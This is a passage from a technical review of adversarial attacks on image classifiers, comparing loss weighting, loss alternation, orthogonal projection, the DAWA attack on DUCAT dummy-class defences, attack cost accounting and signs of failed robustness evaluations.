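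$$g = -\mu \log \sum_i \frac{1}{S_i}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_i(\delta_k)/\mu}$$

This is a smooth version of $\min_i \max_k f_i(\delta_k)$, which takes the best candidate for each loss and then the loss with the lowest best value. The constant $\mu$ sets the amount of smoothing. Differentiating $g$ gives the weight on loss $i$ for candidate $k$:

$$w_{ik} = \frac{1/S_i}{\sum_j 1/S_j} \cdot \frac{e^{f_i(\delta_k)/\mu}}{S_i}$$

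The first fraction favours the loss that is furthest behind, since every loss should reach a high value. The second favours the candidate that already does best on that loss, since any candidate will do. With two losses, two candidates and $\mu = 1$, the weights could look like this:

| | Value of loss 1 | Value of loss 2 | Weight on loss 1 | Weight on loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 3 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
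| Candidate B | 1 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.51 |

Loss 2 gets 69% of the weight because its best value is only 2, and most of that weight goes to candidate B, which achieved that value.

The eight losses are substitutes for one misclassification, so success on any of them could be enough, but the formula weights them as if the attack had to succeed on all of them. It also compares the losses in their original units. One of the automatically found losses is never below about 22,000 and another is always below 1, so the large one would get almost no weight unless the code rescales it or uses a very large $\mu$.

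Guo and colleagues ran each attack for 50 iterations on twelve CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. With five candidates, MOS-Attack was stronger than eight separate Auto-PGD attacks, one per loss, on ten of the seventeen networks. The difference was never more than 0.2 points. MOS-Attack's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation, since it updated five images per iteration instead of eight.

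The choice of losses mattered more. On a large CIFAR-10 network, a version with three candidates reduced accuracy to 66.40% when it used three of the automatically found losses, and to 68.53% when it used cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. With one candidate, combining those conventional losses was slightly worse than using cross-entropy alone on all four networks where Guo and colleagues tested the combination.

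The same three losses work much better when used one after another. Antoniou and colleagues divide a PGD run into equal stages and change the loss at the start of each, continuing from the previous stage's image. Using cross-entropy, then the margin loss, then DLR, they lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.7 points more than the best single loss on each of 25 robust networks. Each attack used 100 steps in total.

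Two of the CIFAR-10 networks appear in both studies, so their results can be roughly compared. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent and the number of times each attack updates a picture.

| Attack | Updates | ResNet-18 | PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, five runs | 250 | 58.24 | 61.28 |
| MOS-Attack, one candidate | 50 | 56.21 | 57.97 |
| MOS-Attack, five candidates | 250 | 55.82 | 57.77 |
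| Eight Auto-PGD attacks | 400 | 55.84 | 57.79 |
| Three losses in turn | 100 | 56.06 | 57.74 |

With only conventional losses and a constant step size, alternation came within a quarter of a point of the best result on the first network and was the strongest attack on the second.

Antoniou and colleagues also compared alternation directly with weighting on fifteen CIFAR-10 networks. A fixed weighted sum of cross-entropy and the margin loss did worse than running 50 steps with each loss separately from the same starting picture, even when they took the better of two sets of weights. Starting the second loss from where the first had finished did better still, beating the sum by 0.5 to 1.3 points. They did not test adaptive weights, which might have narrowed the gap.

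Starting with cross-entropy and finishing with the margin loss worked better than the reverse order on all fifteen networks, perhaps because cross-entropy first keeps several wrong labels within reach and the margin loss then concentrates on the closest. Alternating between the margin loss and DLR, which are much more alike, barely improved the attack.

Antoniou and colleagues suspect that margin decomposition, too, succeeds because it switches losses rather than because it corrects gradient sizes. Ma and colleagues, who proposed the attack, compare its first stage to a search for a better starting point.

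Alternating between the two labels of a dummy pair is less promising, because using cross-entropy on one label raises the other. Both stages would have to treat the pair as one class, for example by using merged cross-entropy first and the merged margin second. Nobody has reported trying this on DUCAT.

### Perturbation spent on goals already met

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) raises a stronger objection to weighted sums. The paper attacks classifiers protected by detectors, so a picture has to fool both. The usual attack minimises $L + \lambda g$, where $L$ is the classifier's loss for the target label and $g$ is the detector's score. It may push the detector's score far below the alarm threshold while the classifier still labels the picture correctly, which the paper calls perturbation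 waste. Choosing a better $\lambda$ may not prevent this, because the value that works at the start of a run can be wrong by the end.

Their first alternative, selective gradient descent, has no weights. If the classifier does not yet assign the picture the target label, the attack takes a step against the classifier. Otherwise it takes a step against the detector. The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step can undo the one before.

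Orthogonal gradient descent removes the conflicting part of a step. If $u$ is the direction that helps the current goal and $v$ the direction that helps the other, the attack moves along

$$u - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

which is at right angles to $v$ and so leaves the other goal unchanged for a small enough step.

One of the defences they attacked, the honeypot defence, resembles DUCAT in giving ordinary attacks an easy path to a harmless result. It trains a network to have weaknesses that attacks find easily, then uses a detector to recognise pictures that exploit them. With the detector set to reject 5% of unaltered pictures, the defence's designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but both new methods succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. With the detector set to reject half of all unaltered pictures and changes limited to 0.01, the orthogonal method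 succeeded 93% of the time and the selective method 50.5%. So avoiding waste was enough at the usual setting, but avoiding conflict made a large difference at the stricter one.

DAWA's adaptive weight addresses much of the objection about waste. Suppose the true label has a logit of 5, its dummy 3 and the best wrong class 4. The wrong class is already above the dummy, so the attack only has to get it above the true label. With $c = 1$, DAWA puts 12% of the weight on the dummy, and with $c = 2$ only 2%. With $c = 0.1$ the share is 45%, so a nearly constant weight would still waste much of its share on the dummy. DAWA's weights also don't depend on whether the wrong class has passed either label. They would be the same if its logit were 2, below both labels.

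Keeping a little weight on a goal that is already met can be useful. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues attacked only the two hardest of their four MNIST networks, the altered pictures fooled all four 29.32% of the time, compared with 48.17% for equal weights. The usual $\ell_\infty$ range also limits the waste from weighting a met goal, because changing one colour value does not reduce how far the others may change. A met goal causes harm only at the colour values where its gradient reverses the direction of the step.

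No choice of weight removes a conflict between the gradients. If the changes that lower the true label's logit raise the dummy's, a weighted sum can only trade one against the other. Projection could help in a DUCAT network, but Yu and colleagues do not test it, and it would not work well with DAWA's signed steps. For example, if changing two colour values in the direction $u = (5, 5)$ lowers the true label's logit and $v = (2, -6)$ lowers the dummy's, projection changes $u$ to $(6, 2)$, which leaves the dummy's logit unchanged. But the sign function turns both $(5, 5)$ and $(6, 2)$ into $(1, 1)$, which raises the dummy's logit. To keep the benefit of projection, the attack would have to use the gradient's actual values or choose signs that do not raise the dummy's logit.

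## How many iterations does a trustworthy result need?

On the CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD-AT and DUCAT, DAWA took three iterations to push accuracy below the 58.61% measured with AutoAttack. Three iterations were enough to prove AutoAttack's figure too high, but not to measure the network's robustness. Accuracy was 32.01% after 100 iterations and 29.52% after the 1,000 iterations of DAWA-mt, and it might fall further with more iterations.

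Yu and colleagues write that DAWA typically passes AutoAttack within three iterations, but they plot the curve for this one network only.

### Why a fast start is not convergence

Switching from DAWA to DAWA-mt had very different effects on the two datasets. The table shows how much further accuracy dropped, in percentage points, and what share of the pictures that survived DAWA this drop represents.

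| Training with DUCAT | CIFAR-10, extra drop | Share of survivors | CIFAR-100, extra drop | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 2.5 | 8% | 6.0 | 36% |
| MART | 0.8 | 2% | 3.6 | 17% |
| Consistency-AT | 2.7 | 8% | 5.0 | 26% |

On CIFAR-100 with PGD-AT, more than a third of the images that looked safe after 100 iterations were not. The longer attack may have missed others too, because CIFAR-100 has 99 wrong classes and 1,000 iterations allow for at most ten runs of 100 iterations each.

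DAWA's fast early progress is due in large part to its step size. The first steps are about 16 colour levels long, the full width of the allowed range, so most colour values can get close to an edge of that range within three iterations. That is enough for pictures near the decision boundary. Similarly, on the network of Mądry and colleagues, a single step achieved three quarters of the drop in accuracy that twenty steps did. The later steps matter for the pictures that are harder to push into a wrong class, and those pictures determine the final figure.

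In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) attacked five defences for 2,000 iterations, marked the pictures that the attack eventually broke, and then repeated the attack to see how those pictures ranked by loss along the way. After 100 iterations, they were spread over the top 60% of the ranking. Much later, they were in the top 5% or even the top 0.1%. The loss after 100 iterations can therefore rule out some pictures that the attack is unlikely to break, but it poorly predicts which of the rest will survive.

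Their attack uses this pattern to save work. At each restart, it drops a growing share of the images with the lowest loss and spends the iterations on the rest. It also uses its earlier successes to decide which logits to push up or down when choosing new starting points. On nearly 50 defences, it reduced accuracy further than existing methods did, with about a tenth of the iterations. On a DUCAT network, the ranking would have to use the merged margin, because otherwise an image safely in the dummy class would rank as promising.

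A flat loss curve does not prove convergence. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes, and the loss levelled off below what Auto-PGD reached. When they gave Auto-PGD a larger iteration budget, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, because it kept its large steps for longer. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

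The length of DAWA's steps also depends on the planned number of iterations. At iteration 50, the steps are 8 levels long in a run of 100 iterations but almost 16 in a run of 1,000. The first 100 iterations of a longer run are therefore a different attack from a complete 100-iteration run.

### What do AutoAttack's 4,900 steps count?

Yu and colleagues count 4,900 steps for AutoAttack, but the iterations of its component attacks do not add up to that number. The attacks also differ in what one iteration involves. A PGD iteration takes one forward and one backward pass. A FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB. Square Attack uses only forward passes.

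| Part of AutoAttack | Iterations or queries | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD, nine targets | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, nine targets | 900 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 6,900 | 7,800 | 1,900 |

The total is 9,700 passes, the same number as in 4,850 iterations of PGD. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) also gives 4,850 as AutoAttack's "complexity". The paper describes this as the number of gradient evaluations, which is actually 1,900, but the match suggests that 4,850 is the number of all passes divided by two. The paper's figure of 1,350 for FAB fits the same rule. The 4,900 is probably 4,850 rounded up.

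By this count, DAWA's maximum per picture is about 2% of AutoAttack's, and DAWA-mt's is about 21%. AutoAttack stops working on a picture after it records a success. If it stopped whenever a picture entered the dummy class, its actual count on DUCAT was far below 4,850. DAWA also stops early, so the real ratio is unknown.

A step count leaves out some of the computation an attack requires. For defences that behave randomly, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each iteration of Auto-PGD, so 100 iterations need 2,000 gradient evaluations. Mao and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for good sequences of attacks, which took three days on a graphics processor. The sequence it found needs only 800 gradient evaluations and beat AutoAttack by 0.07 to 0.68 points on all seven CIFAR-10 defences in their comparison. Choosing DAWA's constant $c$ also took many runs.

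Running time in seconds includes everything an attack does, but it also depends on the hardware, the code and the network's robustness. A targeted attack with nine runs should take nine times as long as an untargeted one. In the experiments of Al-Najjar and Jelasity, it took 7.0 times as long on a CIFAR-10 network, 5.7 times on CIFAR-100 and 5.1 times on Tiny-ImageNet. The ratio was probably lower on the last two because fewer pictures survived the earlier runs, which left less work for the later ones.

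### Almost the strength of nine targets in one run

Al-Najjar and Jelasity wanted an untargeted attack as strong as Auto-PGD with nine targets. Auto-PGD computes one gradient before its main loop. Their basic hybrid uses cross-entropy for that first gradient and the DLR loss for the next 100 steps.

The improved version, A+, adds a few steps at the start of the main loop. At each of them, it takes the label $t$ with the tenth-highest logit, which on CIFAR-10 is the lowest, and maximises the targeted DLR loss with its sign reversed:

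$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2}$$

Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe this as pushing the picture away from $t$. Raising the true logit increases the numerator, but it also increases the denominator, where it appears as $z_{(1)}$, and the effect on the denominator is stronger. Suppose the true label has a logit of 5, the next three labels have 3, 2 and 2, and the tenth has 0. The loss pushes the true label by −0.22, the tenth by −0.33, and the third and fourth by +0.28 each. It does not push the runner-up. The early steps therefore bring other wrong labels closer to the true label before DLR concentrates on the closest one, which may be why they help.

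To determine when to stop doing this, the attack tracks the share of pictures in a batch whose tenth-ranked label has not changed since the previous step. When this share rises by more than its average change so far, the attack switches to ordinary DLR, and it reuses the same switching point for all later batches. If the share goes from 0.30 to 0.33, 0.35 and then 0.60, the attack switches at 0.60.

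The table shows the remaining accuracy in percent and the running time in seconds for four WideResNet-28-10 networks.

| Dataset | Auto-PGD, DLR | Hybrid A+ | Auto-PGD, nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.23 (276 s) | 67.44 (275 s) | 67.29 (1,938 s) |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.59 (216 s) | 38.94 (215 s) | 38.81 (1,241 s) |
| SVHN | 66.21 (739 s) | 64.72 (742 s) | 64.02 (4,965 s) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 32.52 (647 s) | 31.40 (648 s) | 31.28 (3,294 s) |

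On the CIFAR-10 network, the hybrid closed 84% of the gap to the targeted attack without extra computation. The basic version reached 67.67%, so most of the gain came from the cross-entropy start. Using the losses in the opposite order left accuracy at 69.55%. A+ came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on all twelve networks in the study except the SVHN network, where it fell 0.7 points short. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested only the tenth rank.

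Running the targeted attack after A+ lowered the CIFAR-10 figure only from 67.44% to 67.25%, and the two together took 2,080 seconds. That drop matters when comparing defences that are 0.2 points apart, but it hardly justifies seven times the computation when one leads the other by five points.

None of these networks had dummy classes. In a DUCAT network, the runner-up class is usually the true label's dummy, so the early steps of A+ would raise the scores of competing real classes instead. The DLR phase would then go back to raising the dummy's score.

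### The case for cheap single attacks

Xie and colleagues also wanted one strong, inexpensive run. Their Probability Margin Attack (PMA) replaces the logits in the margin loss with probabilities:

$$L_{PM} = p_r - p_y$$

where $r$ is the strongest wrong label. This small change produces a form of adaptive weighting. The gradient is

$$\nabla L_{PM} = p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y) + p_r\,\nabla \log p_r$$

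which combines an untargeted cross-entropy attack and a targeted one, with weights that the network's own probabilities set at each step. Take the logits of 4, 3 and 1 for A, B and C from the earlier comparison of losses. Cross-entropy gives C, the distant rival, 12% of the upward push, while the probability margin gives it 4%. C's share falls to zero as B catches up with A. The attack thus starts out a little spread and becomes concentrated as it nears success.

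PMA takes its two-stage structure from margin decomposition. It uses one term of the loss for the first 25 of its 100 steps and both terms for the rest. On all 29 public networks that Xie and colleagues tested, PMA came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack. When they added Auto-PGD with nine targets, accuracy was 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than under AutoAttack on every network, and the combined attack took a quarter of the time.

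The number of steps allowed affects which attack looks best. When Xie and colleagues limited Liu and colleagues' attack to 100 steps, it left one CIFAR-10 network with 68.85% accuracy, against 67.72% for PMA. But Liu and colleagues' attack gains much of its strength by learning from one restart to the next, and 100 steps allow few restarts. Splitting the 100 steps across several runs did not help PMA, which left the same network with 67.80% accuracy after two runs and 68.18% after five.

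Xie and colleagues argue for attacks that take little compute mainly because they make very large tests possible. They built CC1M, a set of one million web pictures, from a collection of captioned images. Because the pictures have no ImageNet labels, the researchers measured "relative robustness", the share of pictures for which the attack cannot change the network's original prediction. For five leading ImageNet networks, relative robustness was above 59% on the usual test set and below 19% on CC1M, and the ranking of the networks changed. PGD with cross-entropy made the networks look 3 to 12 points more robust on CC1M than PMA did.

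On one of these networks, Xie and colleagues report that PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328, about 31 times as long. Other single attacks with 100 steps took between 688 and 878 seconds, so running times can differ even when the number of steps is the same. Xie and colleagues estimated that AutoAttack would need months for the full million pictures, so they ran it on a random sample of 10,000. If the reported times are for a sample of that size, attacking a million pictures on each network would take about 20 hours with PMA and 26 days with AutoAttack.

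The saving is real, but the number of pictures explains little of the collapse in robustness. A random sample of 10,000 pictures measures an accuracy of 17% to within about 0.7 points, which is precise enough to show the same drop. The kind of picture matters more. Many web pictures show nothing that fits an ImageNet label, and a network's prediction for such a picture is probably easy to change. For testing a new kind of defence, a better-designed attack on a few thousand pictures is a better use of computation than a weak attack on a million.

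### Is the network robust, or did the attack fail?

High robust accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model is robust or the attack failed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* proposes six measurements for detecting signs of a failed attack.

| Warning sign | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty component with a smooth approximation in the backward pass |
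| The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, between a picture and random points very close to it | Average the gradient over many such points |
| The final picture fails, but an earlier one in the same run succeeded | Return the best picture of the run |
| In the last ten steps, the best loss improved by at least 1% of its range over the run | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The picture fools the model that the attack worked on, but not the full system | Include the whole defence in the loss |
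| The attack fails even with no limit on the changes | Change the loss |

Too few steps can make a defence look much stronger than it is. One defence in the study combined several networks, and its designers had tested it with ten steps of PGD. On a sample of 100 pictures, its accuracy was 48% with ten steps and 0% with a hundred. The fourth warning sign had appeared on every picture.

Deep Neural Rejection, another defence in the study, resembles DUCAT. It adds a class for suspected attacks, and PGD sometimes got trapped in that class. Accuracy fell from 75% to 3% when the attack ran for longer and avoided the extra class. But Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 2% without treating the extra class specially, so better steps may explain most of the drop. Auto-PGD with DLR only reduced it to 20%. DUCAT is a harder case, because AutoAttack still overestimated its robustness by 29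 points despite including the same cross-entropy attack.

The warning signs can also be false alarms. An attack with no limit on how much it can change a picture should always succeed, yet Auto-PGD failed this test on at least two of ten pictures for each of six published robust networks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* calls their evaluations unreliable. One of the six comes from a paper whose other networks Xie and colleagues attacked with 17 methods. The extra attacks lowered the accuracy of those other networks by less than 0.2 points. A warning is a reason to try another attack, and the absence of one does not prove that the network is robust.

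A flat loss is weaker evidence of convergence when the steps shrink on a fixed schedule. In a 100-iteration run of DAWA, the last ten gradient steps add up to about 1.5 colour levels. The loss may well be flat by then only because the image is barely changing, so a longer run is a better check.

More restarts help if success depends on the starting point. If an attack on an image succeeds from 5% of random starts, one run will usually fail, but twenty runs will include at least one success 64% of the time, and a hundred runs will more than 99% of the time. If the loss leads every start to the same unsuccessful point, however, more restarts don't help. This can happen with dummy classes, and the attack then needs a different loss.

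Allowing larger changes gives a test with a known answer. With changes of 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey square. A classifier gives all the squares one label, which is right for only 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set. If an attack with changes that large leaves accuracy above 10%, it has failed on some pictures, whatever the defence does.

### The checks applied to DAWA

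DAWA passes the most important check for dummy classes because its stopping test matches the system's final decision. It also returns a successful picture as soon as it finds one, so later iterations can't undo the success.

The ordinary attacks in Yu and colleagues' comparison need the same scrutiny. An evaluator could count the pictures that the system still classifies correctly even though the largest raw output is not the true label. In each of these, the attack ended in the dummy class, so the count would show directly how much of DUCAT's apparent robustness comes from the dummies. Yu and colleagues do not report this count for PGD, MIFPE or AutoAttack.

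The DAWA paper reports less about whether DAWA itself has converged. It plots accuracy over 100 iterations for one network, but gives no loss curves for the images that survive the attack. Such curves should track the merged margin, since DAWA's own loss can rise merely because the true label and its dummy have become equally likely. The paper includes no plot for DAWA-mt, which produced the headline figure of 29.52%.

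The paper contains no tests with several random starts, or with larger or unlimited changes to the pictures. It also does not report how many surviving pictures have a zero gradient, which would be useful to know because DAWA's rescaling does not reliably protect a pair of labels against rounding errors.

These checks could only lower the defence's reported accuracy. They would show how close 29.52% is to the true value. They would also take fairly little compute, because an evaluator would need to run them only on the pictures that survived DAWA-mt, fewer than 3,000 of the 10,000 in the test set.
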